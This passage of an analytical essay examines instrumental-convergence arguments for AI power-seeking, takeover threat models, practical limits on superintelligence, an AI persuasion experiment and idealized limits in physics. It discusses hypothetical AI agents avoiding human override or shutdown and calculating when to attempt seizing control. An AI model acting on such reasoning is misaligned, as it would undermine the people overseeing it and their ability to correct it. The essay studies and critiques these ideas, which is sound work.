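Tarsney gives a more general treatment that partly supports convergence. He imagines an expected utility maximizer about whose goals we know nothing, so that any outcome is as likely as any other to be the one it wants. He proves that if one position allows the agent everything another allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra freedom extends in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

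Survival fits this description, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the outcome that would have happened without it. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, because it takes some idealization to assume that they help with every possible end.

But real choices usually close some possibilities while opening others. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If outcomes the agent likes have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, an agent that dislikes only one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first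 and 1/2 from the second. So which option confers more power depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

This problem disappears as the prize approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome. Every expected utility maximizer likes absolute power at least as much as anything else. Suppose an agent expects a utility of u if it cooperates with people, close to 1 if it tries to take control and succeeds, and 0 if it tries and fails. It tries only if its chance of success is greater than u. An agent that would be content with life among people (u = 0.95) needs near certainty, but a 2% chance is enough for one that would get almost nothing it wants by cooperating (u = 0.01).

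So the prediction is strongest for an agent that could gain absolute power and would be very dissatisfied without it. Tarsney contrasts this with an agent in a world of many powers, like today's, where nobody can aspire to absolute power and trying to gain it is very risky. Instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what such an agent would do.

Tarsney also observes that one agent's power doesn't have to limit another's. If friends ordering pizza would all accept anybody's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's power does limit another's when they want different things and don't defer to each other.

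The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are random and found that some means are convergent, including keeping options open, but he didn't find this for power over others. As Thorstad reports the argument, disempowering people might even close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also pointed out that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition.

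*The Veto Variable* responds that the incentive to avoid human override follows from premises about an agent's persistence, without assuming that goals are drawn at random. But it accepts part of Gallow's point, that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The hub example supports this, since knowing that three endings are better than one doesn't settle the choice unless we also know how large the charge is.

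### From some convergence to catastrophe

Thorstad argued in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that the leading theorems face five challenges. In the 2026 paper he adds that even a true claim about what agents will pursue doesn't establish how much of it they will pursue. Most people want money, but few rob banks, and hardly anybody seeks permanent control of humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, in which a wide range of agents would pursue something to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

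He raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument for that conclusion. One is that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove, because it matters mainly once an agent is already pursuing something harmful.

His next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single end state in the hub example with nine, in which the agent counts sheep in nine slightly different ways in a place called Dreamland. Nine of the twelve end states are now in Dreamland, so by the same count the agent goes there 75% of the time. If the count is a good guide to behavior, designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a capable agent would notice that the nine states are practically the same and value them alike, then the count is not a good guide, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

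Defenders can say that near-identical states should count as one, and that the outcomes behind the hub differ in ways that matter. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing which differences matter *to the agent*. If the three states behind the hub were equally valuable to it, the hub would be the better choice only 50% of the time.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's values shows little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of arrangements in which he is a criminal, but it doesn't make his upbringing any more likely to have produced one of them. He expects the same to be true of a superintelligence with an imperfect but real capacity for moral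 learning.

It is uncertain whether training resembles an upbringing in this respect. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect shields for protection from monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave good moral reasons. The answer shows that a model can recognize a bad interpretation of its instructions. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model's stated preferences can differ from its behavior, and because a model can know what people want without wanting it.

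Bales and colleagues think the disagreement is about the goals of actual systems. Human intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain these goals, so they may not be typical of goals in general. The thesis could then be true but irrelevant to every system that anyone builds. They make the same criticism of Gallow, who also reasons from randomly chosen desires. If there is reason to think that future systems will have nearly arbitrary goals despite these constraints, Bales and colleagues would like defenders of the thesis to state it more clearly.

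Defenders have a good reply to the demand for a *wide range* of catastrophic agents. They can concede that most convergence is mild, as when a delivery robot recharges its battery and avoids the stairs. The researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose risk argument is Thorstad's target, claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. One such system may be enough for a catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

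The claim about some agents is easier to defend, but capability alone doesn't support it. Its defenders have to argue that developers will produce at least one agent with far-reaching and hard-to-satisfy goals, that nobody will detect those goals before deployment, and that the agent will have a real chance of winning. Tarsney thinks it is at least difficult to be very confident, before deploying a new kind of agent, that training has removed an undesirable tendency. He is also unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, because reliable alignment may turn out not to be hard.

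## What more intelligence cannot supply

An agent with every reason to acquire resources may still be unable to get them, and better thinking would not remove every obstacle. The agent can lack information, depend on details too small to measure, face a problem that takes too much computation, or have to wait for the outside world. People who make limit arguments often deal with obstacles by assuming more capability, on the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent can achieve nearly anything.

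### Missing information

Suppose 1,024 explanations of an event are equally likely and you can ask yes-or-no questions about it. The best question cuts the number in half, so ten questions are enough to find the right explanation, and nobody can reliably do it in fewer. Yudkowsky states the general rule in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which is that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Repeating a message adds no information, and data provide none about a quantity with which they have no correlation.

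Yudkowsky mentions this limit to argue that it is very far away. In his story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern visible only from Earth, where the average IQ is 140. Over a month and a half they spell out about 4 million bits, which turn out to be a picture of another universe. More pictures follow, one every ten years. By the third, physicists have worked out much of that universe's physics, and their descendants eventually outwit the beings who sent the pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be directly considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

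titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a PhD in computational physics, checked the apple claim in 2023. titotal took it to mean that the AI would consider Newton's theory of gravity very likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of some grass. titotal accepted that a few frames could reveal a lot. From two pictures of a slowly turning apple, an AI might infer that objects exist in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. But each further frame of the same fall adds less, and none of them shows that masses attract each other.

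The attraction between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. Two 0.1 kg apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times as much. titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass. Using the corrected figure, each apple moves about 1.3 billionths of a meter in ten seconds. If the image covers a meter with 2,000 pixels, that is less than a 300,000th of a pixel. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

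An AI that sees only the falling apple has simpler explanations than Newton's theory. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as the apple. General relativity differs from Newton's theory in effects such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers needed long records to detect. titotal revealed that both example pictures came from computer graphics software that simulates neither theory of gravity, so an AI that became confident of general relativity after seeing them would have been right by luck.

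Defenders can reply that the laws of physics are short. The equations of general relativity might fit into a kilobyte of code, while a picture contains megabytes of data. Some of titotal's alternatives are also less natural than they look. In three dimensions, an influence that spreads out evenly from its source weakens with the square of the distance, so an inverse-square law is a better guess than an inverse-cube law. But an explanation of the picture also has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet, which takes far more code than the laws do. The picture's megabytes also record things like the apple's color, not gravity.

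The two sides also disagree about what it means to consider a hypothesis. A reasoner with enough computation could list every short set of equations, so its list would include general relativity before it saw any apple. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible if considering a theory only means listing it. It is much less plausible that the AI could rely on the theory, for example to correct satellite clocks.

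Bayes' rule shows why thinking longer doesn't help here. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Suppose the AI initially thinks that a uniform pull from the ground is 100 times as likely as attraction between masses. Both hypotheses predict that the apple falls in the same way, so P(D | H) is the same for both, and the ratio is still 100 to 1 after a thousand videos. To change it, the AI needs an observation that the two hypotheses predict differently, such as the slightly weaker pull at the top of a mountain.

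Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses the same rule to argue that an agent can't improve its predictions very far by modifying itself. He lists four things that determine how good its predictions are. The agent can calculate the rule more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its prior, P(H), which is by definition whatever it believed before seeing the data. It can also use better data, but it has to get that from the world.

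Benthall's claim about the prior is the weakest, because real reasoners haven't thought of every hypothesis. Astronomers had data showing the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by 1859, but nobody had the idea that properly explained it until Einstein did in 1915. Benthall's other limits apply to an agent that changes only its own program. As he acknowledges, an agent could also obtain faster hardware and more data, and how difficult that is depends on its environment. Convergent instrumental goals would lead an agent to seek such resources.

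titotal grants that no real AI would be as restricted as the one with the webcam. Even the characters in Yudkowsky's story don't rely on the pictures alone, since they later break into the aliens' computers and read their physics papers. An AI that can read has access to the results of centuries of experiments. Missing information is therefore a serious limit mainly where nobody has made the relevant observation, or where somebody keeps it secret.

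### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀, the error after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast errors grow. Predictions become useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely divides δ₀ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to T. The next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

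Suppose a marble rolls through a machine in which any error in its predicted position doubles every second, and a prediction is useless once it is off by a meter. If you know the marble's starting position to within a millimeter, you can predict its path for about 10 seconds, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000. Knowing it to within a micrometer gives you 20 seconds, and a nanometer 30. To predict a full minute, you would need to know it to within about 10^-18 meters, far less than the width of a proton. Quantum mechanics rules out anything like that precision for a rolling marble, so no agent, however intelligent, could predict its path that far ahead.

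Weather is the best-known case. After about ten days, detailed forecasts do worse than the historical average for that place and time of year. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that the computing power used in forecasting has grown exponentially while accuracy has grown only linearly. Small disturbances in the atmosphere also grow faster than large ones, so extra precision probably extends forecasts by even less than the formula suggests.

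Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. We can forecast that January in Oslo will be colder than July, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a particular day next January. Averages like these are stable in many chaotic systems, though in some they also drift chaotically.

An agent that can act may not need a long forecast. Suppose it measures the marble's position once a second to within a millimeter and nudges it back to the intended path. The error doubles to about two millimeters before the next correction, so the agent can keep the marble on course for hours. A person can similarly balance a broom on one hand without knowing where it would fall. Chaos can also help an agent, since tiny pushes have large effects.

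This method requires the agent to keep observing and acting. If it loses contact with the system, errors start growing again. The agent may also face opponents who make corrections of their own, or who choose their moves with random numbers so that it can't anticipate them. In these cases, being more intelligent than the opponents may not be enough to control the result.

The same distinction applies to predictions about people. Single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, but researchers don't know whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect what people do. If it does, no agent could predict exactly what you will be thinking next week. But shopkeepers who cut prices don't need to know what each customer is thinking, and a good manipulator can adjust to each answer. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to a plan that depends on predicting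 a long chain of exact events, but a weak objection to the claim that an agent will find some way to get what it wants.

### Problems that take too much computation

An agent can have all the relevant information and still be unable to work out the answer. A chess position typically allows about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting each player's separately, involves about 35^d positions. A thousandfold increase in computation lets the agent look only log(1,000)/log(35), or about 1.9, moves further.

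| Positions examined | Turns of full search |
|---|---|
| 10^9 | 5.8 |
| 10^12 | 7.8 |
| 10^15 | 9.7 |
| 10^18 | 11.7 |

Fully searching a game in which each player makes 40 moves would involve more than 10^123 positions, which exceeds the limit of about 10^122 bits that Aaronson cites for any observable process.

Chess programs avoid most of this work. Once a program has found a reply that refutes a move, it can stop examining that move. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to about its square root, so a thousandfold increase in computation adds nearly four turns of lookahead instead of two. Programs also stop searching long before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. Go allows far more moves per turn than chess, but KataGo plays at a superhuman level with very little search because its network judges positions so well. The size of the tree rules out perfect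 play by full search, but an agent doesn't need perfect play to beat people.

For many practical problems, a nearly right answer is good enough. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a large number of cities, but a delivery company can use a route that is a few percent too long. The lack of a fast method matters more when a nearly right answer is worthless, as with the encryption key in Yudkowsky's time-machine example.

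Thorstad argues that extra computation brings diminishing returns. According to Thompson and colleagues, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and the prediction of oil reserves. Thorstad adds that transistor counts on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would be about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

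Whether a linear gain is small depends on the scale. In the Elo system used for chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds 100 rating points. A thousandfold increase then adds 300, enough to score about 85% of the points in games against the old version, and a millionfold increase adds 600, enough for about 97%. The odds against the old version grow exponentially with the rating. If what matters is whether an agent beats its opponents, diminishing returns on the rating scale may do little to protect them.

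### Waiting for the outside world

Some work doesn't go faster when people think faster. Cells divide at their own speed, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. If a ten-year project includes eight years of waiting, even instant thinking saves only two years.

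Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from more intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He still predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which is also about a tenfold speedup.

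A good enough experimenter can often shorten the wait. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, and a test takes a month. Testing one compound at a time takes about 500 months on average, or nearly 42 years. If a test can tell you whether a mixture contains the working compound, you can test half of the compounds together, keep the half that contains it, and repeat, which takes ten months. You can also number the compounds in binary and make ten mixtures, one for each digit, where each mixture contains the compounds that have a 1 in that position. You can then run all ten tests at the same time, and after one month the results give you each digit of the working compound's number.

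Better planning has reduced 42 years to a month, but it hasn't reduced the number of yes-or-no results below ten, and it can't make the month shorter. It also depends on the compounds in each mixture not reacting with each other. Anyone estimating how much a superintelligence could speed up a field has to know which of these conditions hold there.

Thorstad also argues that researchers in each field make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. He thinks that using AI researchers won't prevent such declines, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

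This is good evidence that progress requires more and more effort. But chips kept improving over those four decades because companies spent enough on research to make up for the falling productivity. If AI systems can do research, people could expand the effort much faster by running more copies. Thorstad answers that other bottlenecks would remain, since new chips need factories, materials and energy. He is arguing against the claim that AI would improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed people. His arguments mostly concern how fast that could happen and how long it could continue, so a system could still become much better than people at many things over a longer period.

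### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to these limits in some areas that matter. They call the remaining errors "irreducible" because they come from randomness in the events themselves. If an election will depend on whether it rains, and nobody can predict rain a month ahead, the best forecast at that point is a probability. A superintelligence can't improve on a person who already gives the right one. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

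*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that people are poorly placed to judge how random the world is. Protein structure predictions had been stuck at about 40% accuracy until AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, reached about 90%. A better method removed most of the errors, which had looked hard to remove. The essay also cites chess master David Levy's 1996 prediction that Garry Kasparov would beat Deep Blue six games to none. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later.

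The chess example is less relevant, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess. The protein example is better, but AlphaFold's success also depended on information, since it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Neither example shows that forecasting or persuasion has the same room for improvement.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on persuasion, in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

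The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a good chance. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited the best to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

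| Persuaders | Average shift toward the proposal, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI average. So skilled people had not reached the limit of persuasion in text conversations with strangers about policy.

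The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly a debater's message length and reply time, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to +1.6 points. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

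These models were therefore no better than the best-prepared people at choosing what to say in 50 words. Debaters may already reach the limit of how persuasive a short message can be, or the result may only reflect the models and their instructions, since the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information. Either way, the AI still won by sending longer messages.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against canvassers from a company that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

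The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. The researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

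These results contradict the idea that human persuaders are already near the limit, but they don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction. Participants lose nothing by changing a survey answer, and giving some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity hardly goes against their interests. They had also volunteered for paid conversations with strangers. Someone who claims that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything would need evidence of large effects on people who have something to lose and who can end the conversation or ask a friend.

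## When the infinite case describes the finite one: limits in mathematics and physics

Many theorems describe ideal agents that, unlike real ones, never run out of time or computation. Using such a theorem to predict what a real agent will do relies on an idealization. Physicists use idealizations all the time, treating surfaces as frictionless, fluids as continuous and samples of gas as infinitely large, and their predictions are usually excellent. But some idealizations are badly misleading, and physicists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to tell which.

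### Regular and singular limits

The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has two solutions when ε is a small positive number. They are about 0.99 and −101 when ε is 0.01, and about 0.999 and −1,001 when ε is 0.001. When ε is exactly zero, the equation becomes x − 1 = 0, which has only one solution, x = 1. As ε shrinks towards zero, one solution approaches 1 and the other decreases without bound, so the second has no counterpart at ε = 0.

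A limit is regular if the cases near it approach it smoothly. For example, the solutions of x² + εx − 1 = 0 are about 0.995 and −1.005 when ε is 0.01, and exactly 1 and −1 when ε is zero. A limit is singular if what happens at the limit differs in kind from what happens near it. For example, εx² + x − 1 = 0 has two solutions for every positive ε, however small, but only one when ε is zero.

The physicist Michael Berry illustrates singular limits with a maggot in an apple. Biting into an apple and finding a maggot is unpleasant, finding half a maggot is worse, and finding a tenth of one is worse still, because the less you find, the more you have eaten. By this reasoning, finding no maggot should be worst of all, but it usually means that the apple is fine.

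Whether the equation with ε = 0 is a good guide depends on what you want to know. If ε is really 0.01, it gives the solution near 1 with an error of only 1%, but it gives the wrong number of solutions for every ε above zero.

The missing solution is roughly −1/ε, so we can recover it by measuring x in units of 1/ε, writing x = y/ε. The equation then becomes y² + y − ε = 0, which has the solutions 0 and −1 when ε is zero. The solution y = −1 is the one that disappeared. The solution y = 0 corresponds to the one near x = 1 but tells us very little about it, so we need both versions of the equation to describe both solutions.

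People often confuse the value a property approaches as the finite cases grow with its value in the infinite case. In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher John Norton (2012) separates the two by stretching or enlarging a sphere of radius 1 and following the ratio of its surface area to its volume.

| What happens to the sphere | Ratio approached | Infinite shape | Ratio of the infinite shape |
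|---|---|---|---|
| Its two halves move apart, with a cylinder between them | 2 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| It stretches in one direction into an ellipsoid | 3π/4, about 2.36 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| It grows equally in all directions | 0 | None | None |

An infinite cylinder is a good guide to a very long capsule, the first shape, but a poor guide to a very long ellipsoid. The ellipsoid tapers along its whole length and the cylinder doesn't, so somebody who studied only the cylinder would be about 15% off. The last row has no infinite shape to study, because all the points of an infinitely large sphere would have to be infinitely far from its center, and no such points exist.

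### A fluid without viscosity

In 1752 the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert published a proof that a body moving steadily through a fluid with no viscosity experiences no drag. Viscosity is the friction between layers of fluid that slide past each other. Without it, the fluid parts in front of a ball, speeds up around the sides and closes up again behind. The pressure on the back of the ball then balances the pressure on the front. Air and water have very little viscosity but can cause a lot of drag, as anyone who has put a hand out of the window of a moving car knows.

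Engineers compare bodies using a drag coefficient, which is the drag force divided by the body's frontal area and by half the fluid's density times the speed squared. The Reynolds number, which is speed × size × density / viscosity, measures how little viscosity matters overall. A smooth ball's drag coefficient is roughly 0.4 to 0.5 at Reynolds numbers of both 1,000 and 100,000, so cutting the viscosity to a hundredth barely changes the drag. But d'Alembert proved that the coefficient is zero at zero viscosity.

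The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl explained the discrepancy in 1904. A fluid with any viscosity sticks to the surface of the ball, while fluid a short distance away moves past at nearly full speed. The speed changes within a thin boundary layer, whose thickness is roughly the size of the ball divided by the square root of the Reynolds number. For a 10 cm ball at a Reynolds number of 10,000, that is about 1 mm. If the viscosity falls by a factor of 100, the layer becomes ten times thinner and the speed changes ten times more steeply across it, so friction still matters there.

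The friction slows the fluid in the layer. On the back half of the ball, this fluid has to move towards higher pressure, and it is too slow to get all the way around. It breaks away from the surface and leaves a low-pressure wake that pulls the ball back. Outside the layer and the wake, the fluid moves almost as if it had no viscosity, so d'Alembert's equations still work well there. Prandtl used them for the outer flow and separate equations for the layer, much as we needed two versions of the equation with ε.

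A thin plate that moves edge-on leaves almost no wake. As long as the flow in its boundary layer stays smooth, its drag is proportional to the square root of the viscosity, so the drag falls to a tenth when the viscosity falls to a hundredth. Unlike the ball, the plate approaches d'Alembert's result. Someone who knew that the viscosity was tiny but didn't know the body's shape couldn't predict whether the drag would approach that result.

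### Why it is hard to prove that kettles boil

When water boils at a fixed pressure, its density drops suddenly at one temperature. This is a phase transition, and so is the sudden change when a magnet's atoms flip from one direction to the other. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behavior of matter from its particles, starts from a sum over every state s the particles could be in:

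Z = Σ exp(−E(s)/kT)

Here E(s) is the energy of the state, T is the temperature and k is a constant. Physicists calculate the free energy, F = −kT × ln Z, and get quantities such as density and entropy from the slopes of F. A sudden jump in one of these quantities requires a kink in F. But each term in the sum Z is positive and varies smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of such terms is also positive and smooth, so its logarithm is smooth, and F has no kink. A system of finitely many particles therefore cannot have a perfectly sudden transition.

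An infinite sum of smooth terms can have a kink, which a finite sum of them cannot. Physicists were slow to accept that they needed an infinite sum to describe phase transitions such as boiling, and they put the matter to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals. In 1944 Lars Onsager found the kink exactly in a model of a flat magnet with infinitely many atoms. But real water boils even though a liter of it has a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10^25.

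Callender (2001), in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously*, sets out the puzzle as four claims that can't all be true:

1. Real systems have finitely many particles.
2. Real systems have phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs when the mathematics has a singularity, such as a kink in F.
4. Statistical mechanics governs phase transitions.

Some writers have given up the fourth claim and concluded that boiling is something new that can't be explained by the behavior of the particles. Callender gives up the third claim instead. Classical thermodynamics describes boiling as a perfect jump for convenience, and he argues that physicists were wrong to turn this description into a definition. In a kettle, the change is so steep that nobody can distinguish it from a jump. In computer models with fewer particles, the peaks that should be infinitely high come out rounded. Norton quotes the physicist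 Michael Fisher, who says that experiments on small samples show the same rounding.

### Whether the infinite case explains the finite one

In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2004), the philosopher Robert Batterman defended the infinite case against Callender. He argued that the difference between water and steam is a real discontinuity, so a faithful description needs a curve with a real kink. A finite system's almost kinked curve is not enough, because "smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear".

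His other example is a dripping faucet. Just before a drop falls, the neck of water that holds it becomes thinner than anything else involved, including the faucet. Its shape then stops depending on where the water came from, so a drop thrown up by a wave breaks in the same way. Physicists derive this shape from equations that treat water as continuous and that give infinite values at the moment of breaking. Water is really made of molecules, but their details hardly affect the shape at larger scales. (The rule has exceptions. When a fluid drips through a much thicker one, the shape does depend on how the drop started.)

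Batterman argues that the infinite case shows which details don't matter. Berry's work on light supports a similar idea. Ray theory predicts that the edge of a rainbow is infinitely bright, whereas wave theory predicts a finite brightness and faint extra bands inside the main arc. As the waves become shorter compared with the raindrops, the edge gets brighter and the bands crowd together, but ray theory alone has no bands. Batterman thinks we need the structure of the rays as well as the waves to understand the pattern. His critics reply that wave theory is enough to calculate it.

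Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, agrees that physicists need the infinite limit to derive a perfect jump, but argues that a weaker version of the behavior appears before the limit. He uses a function that equals −1 for x below −1/N, rises in a straight line to +1 at x = 1/N, and stays there. At x = 0.01, its value is 0.1 when N is 10, 0.5 when N is 50, and 1 when N is 100 or more. In the limit, the function jumps from −1 to +1 at zero.

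At x = 0.01, the function has the same value in the infinite case as it does for every N from 100 onwards. The infinite case seems mysterious if we ask only whether the function has a jump, because it has none for any finite N. Similarly, the more atoms a magnet has, the more steeply its magnetization changes as the outside magnetic field passes through zero. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if its infinite version has a singularity and the finite one is large enough. Under this proposal, water boiling in a kettle counts as a phase transition, but nothing that four atoms do has to count as one.

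In his reply, Norton distinguishes approximations from idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of the system we care about. An idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one we care about. For a stone falling through thin air, the formula "speed = g × time" is an approximation. An imaginary stone that falls through a vacuum and obeys the formula exactly is an idealization.

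Some approximations can't be turned into idealizations. A formula for exponential growth describes a colony of bacteria better as the colony gets larger, but an infinite colony can't double in size. Infinite systems can also behave in ways that finite ones don't. Norton proves that an endless row of masses joined by springs could start moving from rest with no outside push, because each mass gets its push from the next one and there is no last mass. This breaks the conservation of energy, which every finite row obeys. So physicists can describe a large finite system using the values its properties approach as the system grows, without believing anything about an infinite one.

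Norton adds that showing that real boiling involves a perfect jump would refute the theory that water is made of atoms. Butterfield quotes Batterman admitting in 2010 that he had spoken "rather sloppily" of physical singularities and that the water in a real kettle has finitely many molecules.

The philosopher Laura Ruetsche (2011), in *Take it to the Thermodynamic Limit*, argues that we shouldn't take warnings like Callender's too seriously. Fraser reports her reason, which is that infinite quantum systems have mathematical structures she considers essential for explaining phases. On the other side, Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, define what makes a finite system "large" and argue that phase transitions in such systems are singularities in the making.

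This dispute is mostly about explanation, since everyone agrees that the infinite model predicts the behavior of kettles very well. Callender, Butterfield and Norton have the better case that real systems do not have perfect jumps. Batterman's point about irrelevant details can hold without such jumps, because finite systems also become less sensitive to those details as they grow.

### Three tests for a limit

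The examples suggest three questions to ask before using a perfect case to predict a real one. One of Butterfield's examples, a roulette wheel analyzed by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, illustrates all three. The wheel has N equal arcs, alternately red and black. Poincaré proved that as N increases, the probability of red approaches 1/2, even if the person spinning it favors some parts of the wheel, as long as the bias changes smoothly around it.

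People have to check separately for each property whether the finite cases approach the limit, because the same limit can be a good guide to the value of a function and a bad guide to whether it jumps. The finite cases do approach the limit for the wheel, and Poincaré's proof shows that this is because neighboring arcs have almost the same chance of winning, so the bias nearly cancels. Drag on a thin plate approaches d'Alembert's zero, but drag on a ball doesn't.

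Finite cases can approach their limit quickly or slowly. Suppose a wheel has N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and the chance of stopping at a point rises steadily from zero at the start of one red arc to its highest value just before the wheel comes back round to that point. The probability of black is 1/2 + 1/(2N), which is 75% with two arcs, about 51.4% with 36, and 50.05% with 1,000. If the chance changes 100 times more steeply from point to point, it can take 100 times as many arcs to guarantee the same accuracy. A proof that the finite cases approach the limit may not show how large N must be. Similarly, one multiplication method is only known to be faster for impossibly long numbers.

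The speed at which a system approaches its limit also matters for limits in time. Callender borrows the physicist Shang-keng Ma's example of boiling water poured into a cup. For a few seconds the temperature and volume hardly change, so the water seems to have settled. An hour later it has settled at room temperature. After two or three days it has visibly evaporated, and over some years even the molecules of the empty cup start to escape. A theory of the cup's state after infinite time is therefore little help in describing the water soon after it is poured. Callender notes that some properties settle quickly, others slowly and some never.

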